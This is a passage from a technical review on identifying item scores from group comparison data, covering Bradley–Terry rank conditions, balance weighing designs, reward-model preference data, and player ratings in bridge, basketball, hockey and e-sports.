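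Ratings from automated judges aren't independent either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times on one benchmark, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Different models also make correlated errors, so combining them helps less than it would if they were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families. If they are worth two independent votes, the figure in the title, their errors have an average correlation of roughly 0.4.

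When a human judge's errors are correlated, more judgments are needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule by which detecting a 56% win rate with 90% power takes about 731 independent judgments. If each annotator supplies 20 judgments, and the errors within each set of 20 have a correlation of just 0.1, the requirement rises to about 2,120.

### How items end up in groups

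Fitting the scores takes the list of groups as given. Bonhomme states that for teams of economists and inventors, this requires who works with whom to be unrelated to luck that affects the whole team, once the members' abilities are fixed. Strong researchers can seek each other out without causing bias, because the model already accounts for their ability. The assumption fails if people join a project because they know it is promising, since the project's advantages are then counted as part of their ability. Fang and colleagues describe a stricter assumption behind much Bradley–Terry analysis, that the choice of what to compare is unrelated to strength itself.

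Selection can enter through Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured rating would be about two standard errors too high, because it would be the highest only by chance. The paper also found that the site had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and shows that removals can violate the Bradley–Terry assumptions. For example, a model removed before users' prompts change is never tested on the prompts that determine other models' later ratings.

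Grouping responses by the model that wrote them creates a similar problem. Suppose two models answer the same five prompts, a judge compares the two sets, and the first model's neat formatting adds 2 to its log-odds of winning. An additive model with no separate term for formatting has to include those 2 points in the item scores. If it spreads them evenly, each of the first model's answers gains 0.2 and each of the second's loses 0.2, regardless of content. A neural reward model may instead learn to reward some other feature that the first model's answers share, such as a favourite opening phrase.

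### What matching on prompts removes

Matching the two sets on prompts removes from the score difference anything that affects both answers equally, such as a hard prompt that lowers both scores by the same amount. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models' averages by 2Cov/n, where Cov is the covariance of their expected scores on a question. If the scores have equal variance, no sampling noise and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves this variance.

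Shared prompts therefore make one model's average less certain than it would be if the answers were independent, but make the difference between two models more precise. *Who Gets Named* applies a design-effect correction when comparing prompts but not when comparing models that answered the same prompts, where the correction would increase the estimated uncertainty even though sharing prompts reduces it.

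Matching prompts doesn't remove any consistent difference between the models. In the fixed pair that Curci and colleagues examined, for example, the preferred answers would still tend to be longer. Adding prompts narrows the confidence interval around the gap between the models, but that gap still reflects length as well as quality. Matching also leaves differences that vary by prompt, such as when one model is better at code and the other at poetry, and a single verdict on the two sets of answers doesn't separate these differences.

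### What random regrouping adds

A developer can use the same prompts in both sets but randomly decide, for each prompt, which model's answer goes into which set. Effects that apply to a whole set, such as its position on the screen or the impression made by a uniform layout, are then no longer tied to one model. Over many regroupings, these effects add noise instead of consistently favoring the same answers. Each answer also appears alongside different answers, which makes its contribution easier to separate from theirs.

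Regrouping doesn't remove the effect of an answer's own features. If judges favor bullet points regardless of the other answers in the set, a bulleted answer has an advantage in every set. Removing that advantage takes another step, such as rewriting all the answers in one format. Fang and colleagues also describe Bradley–Terry models that add measured features to each item's score, which would let an analyst estimate the effect of length or bullet points separately. This works only for features that someone has measured.

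Random regrouping requires new verdicts, because the old ones apply to the old sets, and the new verdicts are usually closer to chance. Suppose one model is better by 0.25 on each of eight prompts. Its complete set leads by 2 and wins 88% of the time under the logistic model. Mixing the two models' outputs partly cancels these advantages, so the typical gap falls to 0.71, and a set with that lead wins 67% of the time. Mixing also prevents the judge from assessing a property of one model's whole output, such as its variety, which may have been the reason for comparing sets.

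## When can item scores be recovered from group results?

Random regrouping can separate an item's score from the scores of the items grouped with it, but not every set of regroupings does so. An analyst can check this from the list of groups before anyone judges them. The check assumes that item scores add up to the group's score and that there are unlimited independent judgments, so it describes the best case.

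Suppose four responses, a, b, c and d, have scores of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. Judges compare two of them against the other two, and ab–cd means that a and b are compared against c and d. The comparison matrix has three rows, one for each way of splitting the responses into two pairs.

| Comparison | a | b | c | d | Log-odds | First pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab–cd | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.6 | 83% |
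| ac–bd | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| ad–bc | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

With enough judgments, the analyst can estimate the win rates, and therefore the log-odds, as precisely as needed, but must then infer the item scores from those log-odds.

### The rank condition

Let G be the comparison matrix, with one column for each of the k items, and let v be the list of item scores. The model's log-odds are then Gv. Two lists of scores, v and v′, give the same predictions exactly when Gv = Gv′, or G(v − v′) = 0. The results therefore determine the scores if Gu = 0 only when u = 0, which means that G has rank k.

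Huang and colleagues prove that each of their fitting methods has a single solution exactly when G has rank k. Their least-squares method solves GᵀGv = Gᵀd, where d holds the observed log-odds, and this equation has one solution exactly when GᵀG is invertible. If GᵀGu = 0, then uᵀGᵀGu, which is the sum of the squared entries of Gu, is also 0, so Gu = 0. GᵀG is therefore invertible exactly when G has rank k.

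For maximum likelihood, the curvature of the loss in any direction u is

Σ nᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(Gu)ᵢ²

where nᵢ is the number of judgments on comparison i and pᵢ is the predicted win rate. Every factor except the last is positive, so the loss is flat only in directions where Gu = 0. If G has rank k, no such direction exists and the loss is strictly convex.

### The missing constant

When the two groups in every comparison have the same number of items, each row has as many 1s as −1s and sums to zero. Adding 1 to every score then leaves the difference between the groups' total scores unchanged, so the rank can't exceed k − 1. Huang and colleagues' bridge data have this form because every match has two partnerships against two. Their condition can't hold for those data, however often the teams change, and they get a single answer only by adding a penalty.

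The usual remedy is to require the scores to sum to zero. For the four responses, this gives four equations:

a + b − c − d = 1.6

a − b + c − d = 0.8

a − b − c + d = 0

a + b + c + d = 0

Adding all four gives 4a = 2.4, so a is 0.6. Adding the first and last and subtracting the other two gives 4b = 0.8, so b is 0.2. The same method gives −0.2 for c and −0.6 for d.

Repeating ab–cd a million times can't replace the other comparisons. It would establish the difference of 1.6 between the group totals very precisely, but with the zero-sum rule this shows only that a + b is 0.8 and c + d is −0.8, so response a could score 0.4 or 5. Adding ac–bd is still not enough. Together, the two results show that a beats d by 1.2 and b beats c by 0.4, but scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and −1.1 for a, b, c and d fit both results, and they put b above a.

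Scores are easier to recover from comparisons between single items. David, in *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs*, requires at minimum that the design be connected, meaning that any split of the items into two sets has at least one comparison across it. Fang and colleagues explain that a connected design determines every score in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model once a rule, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, fixes the additive constant. With groups, the single comparison ab–cd links all four responses but leaves most of their scores unknown.

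Comparing groups of different sizes can determine the constant. With the scores above, a beats bc 65% of the time, but if all the scores were 1 higher, a would win only 40% of the time. But this inference assumes additivity. Suppose the original scores are right and judges also give the longer list a bonus of 1. Then a also wins 40% of the time, and fitting an additive model would wrongly raise all four scores by 1.

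Adding the same constant to every item's score doesn't affect the choice between two responses to a prompt, but it matters when the items are steps and the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Adding 1 to the reward for every step favours long episodes, and comparisons between clips of equal length provide no evidence for or against adding it.

### Items that always appear together

If a guitar and a strap always appear in the same bundles, their columns in the matrix are identical, so the results determine only the sum of their scores. If that sum is 1.0, scores of 0.5 each fit the results as well as 3 for the guitar and −2 for the strap.

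A ridge penalty selects one of these answers by adding μ times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, where μ is a small positive number. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the two scores are equal, so the guitar and the strap each get about 0.5, however small μ is. Huang and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that individuals have equal abilities before any comparisons. That is a reasonable starting point, but the results don't support the even split, because the fit would be the same if customers valued the guitar at 1.0 and the strap at nothing.

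The penalty can also make a poor design look adequate. With only ab–cd, the penalised fit gives a, b, c and d scores of 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, which ties a with b and c with d. With ab–cd and ac–bd, it comes very close to the true scores, but only because the missing comparison, ad–bc, is even. An analyst can detect the problem by changing the penalty, for example by pulling the scores towards values other than zero, which moves any part of the answer that the data don't determine.

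Items that are nearly always grouped together cause a milder version of the problem. If two responses share a group in 96 of 100 comparisons, those 96 results depend only on the sum of their scores. Only the other four give evidence about the difference between the scores, so the estimate of that difference may be very imprecise even though the matrix has enough rank.

### What weighing designs show about precision

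Statisticians studied the same matrix when they worked out how to weigh several objects on a two-pan balance. In each weighing, an object's entry is 1 if it is in the left pan, −1 if it is in the right pan and 0 if it is left off the balance. The reading is the difference in weight between the two pans, plus some error.

Harold Hotelling showed in 1944 that weighing objects together can be much more precise than weighing them separately. If the error in each reading has variance σ², no design with N weighings can estimate a weight with a variance below σ²/N. A design reaches that limit for every object only if every object is on the balance in every weighing and any two objects share a pan as often as they are in opposite pans, which makes the columns of the design matrix orthogonal. *A Remark on the Efficiency of the Designs* gives the same orthogonality condition for its own measure of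 efficiency.

The three rows in the table and a fourth row of 1s form such a design for four objects. After four weighings, the estimate of each weight has a variance of σ²/4, compared with σ² if each object is weighed once by itself.

The row of 1s means putting all four objects in one pan and nothing in the other. Judges can't make the equivalent comparison, which would weigh four responses against none. Calibration laboratories have the same limitation when they only measure differences between objects of nearly equal mass. The National Bureau of Standards' *Designs for the Calibration of Standards of Mass* (1977) notes that such designs never have full rank, and that a standard of known mass supplies the missing equation. The zero-sum rule supplies it for the four responses, but as a convention rather than a measurement.

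Without the row of 1s, the columns can't all be orthogonal. When every comparison splits all the items into two equal groups, the most precise design has every pair of items share a group equally often. In the four-response design, each pair shares a group once and is on opposite sides twice. Wiseman (2003) lists the same three matches as a tournament for four players and notes that the design is unique. Eight responses in groups of four need at least seven comparisons, and seven are enough if each pair shares a group three times and is on opposite sides four times. The Bureau's guide cites tables of balanced designs for up to 13 weights and methods for constructing them for up to 50.

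The benefit for human judgments depends on where the noise comes from. The variance of log-odds estimated from n votes is about 1/[n p(1 − p)]. With 100 votes on each of the three group comparisons, the standard error of each response's score is about 0.10. Spreading the same 300 votes over the six possible comparisons between two single responses gives about 0.13, and matching the groups would take more than 500 votes. This calculation assumes that comparing two pairs is no noisier than comparing two single responses. If each response adds its own noise, as in TrueSkill, the standard error from the groups is also about 0.13, so group comparisons have no advantage.

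A vote also differs from a reading on a balance because it is most informative when the two sides are evenly matched. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for ad–bc but only 0.14 for ab–cd. The best design therefore depends on the scores the analyst is trying to find, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model* (2019) notes. One solution is to choose comparisons as results arrive. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations with single items. Choosing the pair with the least certain outcome recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a strategy designed to separate the items' estimated scores did better.

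Laboratories also make more weighings than the equations require, so that they can detect errors from inconsistent readings. The three comparisons of the four responses don't allow this check because they give only three results for three unknown differences. Some set of scores will fit any results perfectly, even if interactions produced them. The Bureau also recommends including a weight of known value and checking that the calculation gives that value. Developers could do the same with a response that judges have already compared many times on its own.

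### One vote is not a win rate

The rank condition assumes that win rates are known, but reward-modelling datasets often have only one vote for each comparison. Suppose ab beats cd, ac beats bd and ad beats bc, each by a single vote. If all three votes are correct, adding any two of the inequalities shows that a is better than one of the other responses, and doing this for every pair of inequalities shows that a is the best of the four. The order of b, c and d remains unknown.

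The most likely scores are then infinite, because raising a's score always makes the three votes more probable. For single-item comparisons, Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford on when finite estimates exist. The result requires that, for every way of dividing the items into two sets, some item in each set has beaten an item in the other. A penalty also produces finite scores, but their size depends partly on the penalty.

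A neural reward model may still learn sensible differences by combining votes on similar texts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) adds evidence about the strength of each preference, such as how quickly an annotator answered. It uses this evidence to rank comparisons within a similar context, such as one annotator's answers, because some people answer faster than others. In the four-response example, learning that ab won more clearly than ac would put b above c. With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data.

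### Finding the best team without additivity

Some information about the items can be recovered even if group scores aren't sums of item scores. *Dueling Bandits with Team Comparisons* (Cohen, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Mansour, 2021) studies how to find a strong team using only noisy matches between teams with no players in common. It assumes that replacing a player with a better one always improves a team, and that a larger gap in the ranking of teams never reduces the better team's chance of winning.

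Cohen and colleagues prove that group results reveal which of two players is better exactly when some team wins less often after the worse player takes the better one's place. The two players can trade places between opposing teams, or one can replace the other against a third team. In the four-response example, a and c beat b and d 69% of the time. When a and b trade places, b and c beat a and d only 50% of the time, so a is better than b. Similar exchanges put b above c and c above d. Cohen and colleagues rule out exact ties, so the match between ad and bc would have to be very slightly uneven. Recovering the order therefore doesn't require assuming additivity, but recovering the sizes of the gaps does.

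The exchanges sometimes reveal nothing, as in an example Cohen and colleagues give with four players. The team containing the best player wins each of the three possible matches with the same probability, so matches between separate teams can't show who that player's best partner is. An additive model would rate the other three players as exactly equal, although they may have a definite order.

When the gap is visible, finding the best team of k from n players takes on the order of

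(n + k log k) · max(log log n, log k) / Δ²

matches, where Δ measures how clearly the results separate the last player who belongs in the team from the first who doesn't. The number of possible teams grows much faster. Judges of text also have an option that sports leagues don't, because the same response can appear in both groups. Under Cohen and colleagues' assumptions, comparing a and s with b and s directly shows whether a or b is better. In the additive model, s cancels and the comparison has the same row as a plain a–b.

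### When the model scores features

A reward model computes each response's score from features of the text instead of estimating every score separately. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the features. Let Φ be a table with one row per response and one column per feature, and let w be the list of weights. The item scores are Φw, so the log-odds are GΦw. Each row of GΦ contains the difference between the two groups' feature totals. The results determine every weight if and only if the rank of GΦ equals the number of features.

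Suppose items a and b contain a worked example, and items a and c cite a source. Weights of 0.8 for the example and 0.4 for the source reproduce the four scores, up to an added constant.

| Comparison | Difference in worked examples | Difference in sources | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab–cd | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| ac–bd | 0 | 2 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| ad–bc | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparisons ab–cd and ac–bd are now enough, although they weren't when each response had its own score. The model can also score a response that no judge has seen. A response with a worked example but no source should score 0.8 more than one with neither.

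These benefits depend on choosing the right features, and the features can also fail the rank test. If every response has either both a worked example and a source or neither, the data determine only their combined weight of 1.2. A response with an example and no source could then score 0, 1.2 or any other number. Grouping can also make a feature's weight impossible to recover, even if the feature varies freely between responses. If the two groups in each comparison always contain the same number of sources, the source column of GΦ is all zeros, and collecting more votes won't help.

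Giving each item its own score doesn't help isolate a feature's effect. Fang and colleagues point out that a model with both item scores and fixed features needs additional constraints, because the item scores can absorb the features' effects. For example, the model can lower the weight for a worked example by 0.8 and raise the item score of every response that has one by 0.8, without changing any response's total score. The effect of a feature that changes between comparisons, such as a response's position on the screen, is easier to separate from the item scores.

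Language models learn their features during training, so there is no fixed table Φ to check. Two networks can still give the same result for every group in the dataset but different scores to a worked example without a source. The network's starting weights, architecture and training procedure then determine that example's score. A penalty similarly divides the credit between a guitar and a strap, but its effect is much easier to see.

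### One unknown constant for each prompt

Comparing matched sets, which each contain one answer to every prompt, leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, whereas comparing ordinary equal-sized groups may leave only one for the whole dataset. Adding 5 to the scores of both answers to a prompt raises both sets' totals by 5 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Similarly, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that connected comparisons of single answers to one prompt determine their scores only up to a constant, if any scores fit at all.

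With eight prompts and two answers to each, the matrix has 16 columns but a rank of at most eight, so the comparisons can determine at most the gap between the two answers to each prompt. If judges only compare one model's complete set with the other's, the rank is one. A total lead of 2 could then come from a lead of 0.25 on every prompt, or from a lead of 2 on one prompt and ties on the rest. Swapping the two models' answers to some of the prompts gives new rows, and eight well-chosen groupings determine all eight gaps. These groupings can make the columns for the gaps orthogonal, in which case the design reaches Hotelling's limit if every comparison is equally noisy.

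Missing prompt constants don't affect the choice of the best answer to a prompt, or training with a KL penalty, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. But they affect comparisons across prompts. A developer who discards every response with a score below 1, whatever the prompt, relies on constants that the matched sets did not determine. A neural reward model may assign similar constants to similar prompts, but the comparisons provide no evidence that those constants are right.

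### Trajectories and numerical totals

When the items are steps of a trajectory, the environment limits which steps can appear together. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what can be learned from unlimited comparisons in this setting. They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise, and that the group score is a discounted sum of rewards.

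Comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. This result relies on comparing single steps with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero. If all the fragments have the same length, the comparisons can't determine a constant added to every step's reward.

Complete trajectories reveal less. Skalse and colleagues prove that they can't detect potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

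γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, and Φ now stands for any function of the state that is zero in terminal states and has the same value in every starting state. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent walks from an entrance through a hall to an exit. Adding 5 to the reward for entering the hall and subtracting 5 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the total for a complete walk. But each step's score changes by 5, and a clip that ends in the hall gains 5.

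Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal in the same environment, so an agent can learn the right behaviour from step scores that are wrong in this way. A change of environment is riskier because comparisons provide no evidence about steps that were impossible during data collection. If those steps become possible later, their rewards could be anything.

Comparisons can reveal more about trajectories' totals when judges sometimes make mistakes. If judges always choose the trajectory with the higher total, even unlimited comparisons reveal only the order of the totals. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the rate at which they disagree also reveals how far apart two totals are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise in the judges' choices.

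Group totals or averages are more informative than comparisons. In *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, Zhang, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2020) study models that predict a value for each item from its features but train only on information about groups. They prove that group averages can determine the item values, while comparisons between two items determine them only up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to every item's value changes the group averages but leaves the differences between items the same.

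They tested this with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. The table shows mean squared errors for four of their six datasets. For pairwise comparisons, they allowed the best constant shift before calculating the error.

| Training data | Airfoil | Concrete | Housing | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item's own value | 3.8 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Averages of four items | 4.6 | 31.8 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
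| Comparisons of two items | 6.2 | 38.1 | 23.5 | 26.1 |
| Averages used as if they were each item's value | 28.7 | 172.4 | 52.2 | 170.1 |

Training on averages of four values worked nearly as well as training on individual values when the model accounted for the averaging. Treating an average as the value of every member did far worse. Giving every response in a winning set the same label is a similar mistake, although the experiment didn't test preference data. Zhang and colleagues generated the groups to fit their own assumptions, including that the items in a group are independent. They warn that their theory may not hold if people collect data group by group and the members tend to be alike.

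### Reward, attention and defaults

Even a matrix with enough rank can't show why the judges chose as they did. Xing considers judges who notice some differences more easily than others, and who may lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to quality. For two options i and j, the log-odds are

ℓ = η + β(vᵢ − vⱼ)

where v is the value that the judge would assign after careful thought, β is the attention paid to the difference, and η is a default, such as a preference for the answer on the left. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that β is the same for every comparison and η is zero.

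Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate these three quantities. For any values v and any non-negative levels of attention β, setting η = ℓ − β(vᵢ − vⱼ) for each comparison makes the model reproduce every win rate exactly, so collecting more votes can't rule out those values.

Assuming that there are no defaults isn't enough to recover item scores if attention varies between comparisons. Suppose the true scores of four responses are 0.6 for a, −0.2 for b, 0.2 for c and −0.6 for d. Adding the scores in each pair, ab leads cd by 0.8, ac leads bd by 1.6, and ad ties with bc. If judges notice differences well in the first comparison (β = 2) and poorly in the second (β = 0.5), the log-odds are 1.6, 0.8 and 0. An analyst who assumes that β is 1 in every comparison would infer scores of 0.2 for b and −0.2 for c, wrongly putting b above c.

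Unequal attention can reverse the order of two items even when most judges choose correctly in every comparison. Xing gives an example with three single responses, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. In one version, the log-odds are 0.4 for A against B, 0.4 for A against C, and 2.0 for B against C, because the flaw in C is much easier to see next to B. The design is connected, so the Bradley–Terry fit is unique apart from a constant, but it ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

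Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over C should equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, but in that example the lead is 0.4 and the sum is 2.4. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena that were too large to be sampling noise. The three comparisons of four responses don't allow this check. Extra comparisons can show that the model is wrong, but not whether attention or defaults caused the error. Finding the cause takes information beyond the votes, and Xing uses a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements could provide some of it.

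## How well has recovery worked with real teams?

A set of comparisons that meets the rank condition determines every score only if the data are unlimited and the additive model is right. Real teams play a limited number of games, and nobody knows the players' true scores, so researchers judge the estimates mainly by how well they predict games not used to fit the model.

### A bridge tournament

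Huang and colleagues tested their models on the qualifying stage of the 2005 Bermuda Bowl, a major bridge tournament. Each match is played at two tables, with one partnership from each team at each table. Both tables play the same cards, and a team's two partnerships sit in opposite seats, which reduces the effect of a lucky deal. The match result is therefore a fair measure of a team's two partnerships combined, but each partnership's own points depend too much on its cards and opponents to measure its ability fairly.

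The 22 teams played one another once, in 231 matches. Most teams had three partnerships and chose two for each match, so the 69 partnerships played about 14 matches each. Huang and colleagues treated the points awarded to the two teams, which usually add up to 30, as counts of wins, so a 20–10 result counted as 20 wins for one team and 10 for the other.

The models fitted these matches well. After a maximum-likelihood fit to all 231 matches, the ability-sum model ranked both partnerships on one side above both on the other in 51 matches, and the higher-ranked side lost only six of those. Ranking partnerships by their average points separated the sides in this way in 132 matches, but the higher-ranked side lost 35 of them.

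The models were much worse at predicting new matches. Huang and colleagues fitted them to 162 randomly chosen matches and predicted the other 69, repeating this 50 times and choosing the penalty by cross-validation. The models picked the winner barely better than chance and no better than the simple average.

Huang and colleagues blame the tournament's format. Because each pair of teams met only once, removing a match from the training data leaves no direct meeting between its four partnerships. The prediction then depends on indirect evidence, such as A beating B and B beating C, which may be a poor guide to A against C if bridge results are not transitive. Noise could also explain the failure. The models estimated 69 scores from 162 matches, or about 2.3 matches per score, so they could easily fit luck. More matches would help if noise is the problem but not if bridge results are intransitive,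 and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The tournament also contains a real case of items that always appear together. Jordan entered only two partnerships, and both played in all 21 of its matches, so the results give no basis for ranking one above the other. All six methods that Huang and colleagues tried ranked the two next to each other.

For other partnerships, allowing for teammates changed the ranking a lot. One partnership on the second American team, which finished second, ranked 25th out of 69 by average points but between 65th and 67th in four of the team models. It may have been a weak partnership with strong teammates, but models that can't predict new matches are poor evidence for that.

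### Rating players from score margins

Basketball provides far more data, because substitutions divide each game into stints during which the same ten players are on court. Adjusted plus-minus ratings come from a regression with one row per stint:

home margin per 100 possessions = home advantage + Σ(home players' ratings) − Σ(away players' ratings) + error

The rows are the same as in the comparison matrix, but the outcome is a margin in points instead of a win or a loss. A player's rating estimates how much the team's margin would change if that player replaced an average one.

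*Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing* (Sill, 2010) fitted these ratings to National Basketball Association (NBA) games up to February 2009. It then predicted the final margins of games in March and April, given the players who were actually on court. The table shows the root-mean-square error of these predictions in points.

| Method | Seasons of data | Error | Variance explained |
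|---|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | – | 12.58 | 0% |
| Ordinary least squares | 1 | 12.76 | Less than 0% |
| Ordinary least squares | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge regression | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ordinary least squares predicted worse than ignoring the players. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared ratings, made one season almost as useful as three. The penalty is equivalent to assuming that about 95% of players are within six points of average. Sill thinks least squares does badly partly because some teammates nearly always play together, but more generally because it overfits when it estimates hundreds of ratings from noisy margins. The penalty also raised Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd, and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th.

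The gain in prediction has held up. Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Dummy RAPM*, using 19,589 games from 16 NBA seasons. Ridge regression explained 17–18% of the variance in margins. Much of the rest is presumably luck, so even perfect ratings would leave most of the variance unexplained.

When analysts drop players with few minutes from the model but keep the stints in which they played, the model can give the remaining players credit or blame that belongs to the missing ones. Watts and colleagues also tested adding a count of the missing players on each side. This reduced the average error from 12.897 to 12.856 points, with an improvement in 13 of the 16 seasons. The effect is small, probably because few stints involve these players.

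Predicting how new combinations of players will perform is a good test of how a model divides credit between players who usually share the court, and predicting game margins is a weak one. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, estimated player ratings from the 2022–23 season and added them up to predict how five-player lineups that had never played together would score in 2023–24. The error was about 5% lower than when they predicted the league average for every lineup. That improvement is surprisingly large for single possessions, which are mostly luck, and it comes from one season, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

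New lineups are common. An NBA team uses more than 600 in a season, and the average lineup plays only about 17 possessions on offence and 17 on defence. Petridis and Pelechrinis therefore use the sum of the players' ratings as a starting estimate for each lineup, and let the lineup's own results move it. Their method minimises

squared prediction error + λ Σ (lineup rating − league average − sum of players' ratings)²

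The estimate for a lineup with few possessions stays close to the additive prediction, while the estimate for one with hundreds can move away from it. The method improved most on raw lineup ratings when lineups had little data. For lineups with several hundred possessions, the raw ratings were almost as good.

### Players who are rarely apart

Hockey has a worse version of the teammate problem. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) notes that the twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin were almost always on the ice together for Vancouver. Pavel Datsyuk of Detroit spent 90% of his power-play time (when the opponents are a player short) with Nicklas Lidstrom. Ordinary least squares gave Lidstrom a rating of nearly 4 goals per 60 minutes of power play and gave Datsyuk, one of the league's best forwards, a negative rating. With the ridge penalty, Lidstrom's rating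 was 1.37 and Datsyuk's was 0.77.

The new ratings are more believable, but much of the change comes from the penalty, which favours an even split. The remaining 10% of the time had too few goals to measure the difference between the two players well.

Macdonald also found that ridge ratings were generally more consistent from year to year than least-squares ratings. This is encouraging, but players often keep the same teammates, so a wrong division of credit can also repeat every year.

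Goals in hockey are so rare that estimating player ratings requires a regularization penalty, even when no teammates always play together. *Competing Process Hazard Function Models for Player Ratings in Ice Hockey* (Thomas, Ventura and colleagues, 2013) divided five NHL seasons of full-strength play into more than 1.3 million intervals, 98% of which contained no goal. Without a penalty, if a player's team never scores while that player is on the ice, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the player's attacking contribution is minus infinity. The same is true of the estimated reward for a response that loses its only comparison.

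Macdonald's other solution was to rate players by shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. This reduced the standard error of Alex Ovechkin's attacking rating at even strength from 0.18 to 0.07 goals per 60 minutes. But shots are a substitute for goals, so the more precise rating can give a different answer. Lidstrom's rating over four seasons was 19 goals per season when based on goals, but only one when based on shots.

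### Adding terms for pairs

All of these ratings assume that players contribute separately. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Group Comparisons*, added a term for every pair of teammates:

R(G) = Σ w(j) + Σ w(j, q)

The first sum covers the players in group G, and the second covers the pairs. The tests used two online games, Heroes of the Storm and Dota 2, in which teams of five compete and each player controls a character called a hero. Some tests treated the heroes as the items, and others used the people playing.

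The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. The tournament data had 54 heroes, which form 1,431 pairs, and 3,470 players, who form about 6 million pairs. The data covered only 9,610 games, so most pairs of players never appeared on the same team. Li and colleagues estimate that learning every pair effect among 10,000 players would take on the order of 100 million games.

Li and colleagues instead give each player a short list of k numbers, v(j), and replace the separate term for each pair with the dot product v(j)·v(q). If k is 10, the 3,470 players need about 38,000 numbers in total instead of 6 million. The model can then predict how two players will combine even if they have never played together, using what it has learned about each of them from games with other teammates. This is called a low-rank model because the table of pair effects has rank at most k. They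 prove that the number of games the model needs depends on the overall size of the scores and pair effects, and otherwise grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. The overall size may also be larger when there are more players.

A cruder way to limit the number of pair terms is to ignore pairs with little data. *Optimal selection of the starting lineup for a football team* (Deb and Das, 2023) includes a term for a pair of footballers only if they have started at least 30 matches together, and uses a lasso penalty to set most of the remaining terms to zero.

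The table shows how often each model in the e-sports study predicted the winner. The additive column gives the best of four models without pair terms.

| Games and items | Additive | All pairs | Low-rank pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes of the Storm tournaments, heroes | 62.9% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Heroes of the Storm tournaments, players | 84.5% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| Heroes of the Storm public games, heroes | 54.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
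| Heroes of the Storm public games, players | 54.0% | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| Dota 2, heroes | 61.6% | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| Dota 2, players | 66.0% | Out of memory | 68.3% |

Pair terms for heroes improved predictions much more in tournaments than in public games. In tournaments, most of the additive models were right about 60% of the time, and the model with all pairs was right 81% of the time. In public games, the best improvement was from 54.3% to 54.8%, which is little more than the sampling error. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to professionals being better at combining their heroes' abilities. Some of the pairs the model rated highest or lowest fit this explanation. Professional players recognise one of the top five as a strong combination, and most of the bottom five are pairs of heroes with overlapping functions.

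NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published its reviews. One reviewer noted that only tournament heroes showed a large gain, and questioned both ways of defining the items, because using heroes ignores that some people play particular heroes especially well, and using people ignores which heroes they chose. Another reviewer noted that the model with all pairs did worse than plain logistic regression for players in public games, which suggests overfitting.

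Hero pairs may also have helped prediction by revealing who was playing, a problem the reviews don't raise. In the same tournament games, an additive model given only the players' identities was right 84.5% of the time, so some teams must have been much stronger than others. If a strong team often picked the same two heroes, a model that scores pairs could learn a high score for that pair even if the heroes didn't help each other. Single heroes would reveal less, because many teams use each one.

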